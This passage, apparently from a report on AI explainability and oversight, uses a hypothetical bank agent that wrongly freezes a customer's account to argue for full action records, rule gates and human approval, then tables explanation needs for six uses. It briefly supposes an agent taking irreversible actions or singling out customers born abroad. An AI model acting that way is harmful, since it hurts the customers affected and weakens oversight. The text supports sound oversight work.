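Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to look for fraud. The agent detects an unusual payment, looks up the recipient, emails the customer to ask about the payment, and freezes her account when she doesn't reply within an hour. The bank tells her that the main factor was her failure to reply. This is true, but she didn't reply because the agent had emailed an old address. A faithful explanation of the last step would miss that mistake, so the customer needs an account of the whole sequence.

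Small error rates also add up, as with the typing errors in COMPAS. An agent with a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 20 independent steps will make at least one mistake in about 18% of its tasks. If no one reads its work as it goes, the person affected by a mistake may be the first to notice it.

The bank can't always repeat the task to find out what happened. Running the loan rule again gives the same answer, but a website may have changed since the agent read it, and the customer will not respond to a second email as she did to the first. So the bank has to save what the agent saw and did at the time. The agent's written reasoning is a useful part of that record, but relying on it alone is risky, especially when tools supplied the information, as the results of Gema and colleagues suggest.

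The bank could also require the agent's most serious actions to pass a simple rule, like the ten-factor rules that Arunkumar and colleagues studied. It might allow a freeze only if the payment is over £1,000, the recipient is new and the agent has tried to reach the customer in two ways. The bank could then explain exactly why the rule permitted a particular freeze, even if the agent were opaque. It still could not say why the agent proposed that freeze and not another, or whether the agent singled out customers born abroad.

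An explanation written afterwards also can't stop an agent from doing something irreversible. To prevent that, the bank would have to limit what the agent can do or make it wait for a person's approval. An overseer may approve requests without judging them, but one who sees three serious requests a day is more likely to read them than one who sees 300.

### Six uses compared

In *Task 1*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, advises organisations to start by explaining the reasons for a decision and who is responsible for it, and then to add more depending on the setting and the possible harm. Sorting complaints for a luxury shop calls for much less explanation than deciding which critical-care patients to see first. A tool that filters job applications calls for evidence of fairness, while one that looks for cancer in scans calls for evidence of safety and performance.

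For a family practice that uses AI to decide which patients are urgent, *AI Triage in Primary Care* recommends a short list of the main reasons for urgency, an indication of how certain the system is, a prompt that requires a human decision in risky, unusual cases, and safety advice for the patient that matches the stated reasons. It also warns against giving nearly identical patients inconsistent reasons.

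The table places six uses by their impact on people and their degree of automation.

| Use | Impact | Automation | Explanation it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a shop's complaints | Low: a slower reply | Acts alone | A general notice of how the shop sorts complaints, and a way to reach a person |
| Finding cancer in scans | Very high: a missed tumour | Advises a radiologist | For the radiologist, a finding to check against the scan, and the system's test results and known weaknesses; for the patient, the doctor's reasons and the part AI played |
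| Deciding which patients are urgent | High: delayed treatment | Stands unless staff overrule it | For staff, the main reasons, the uncertainty and a warning about unusual cases; for the patient, the reason and what to do if symptoms get worse |
| Credit score that lenders nearly always follow | Moderate to high: no loan | Advises in name, decides in practice | From the agency, how it actually used the person's data; from the lender, how much the score counted and any other reasons |
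| Filtering job applications | High: no interview | Acts alone | For the applicant, the criteria, the main factors and a person to appeal to; for an auditor, rejection rates for different groups |
| Agent that freezes bank accounts | High and immediate: no access to money | Acts alone | For the customer, an immediate reason and a quick human review; for the bank and its auditor, a full record of what the agent saw and did and which rule allowed it |
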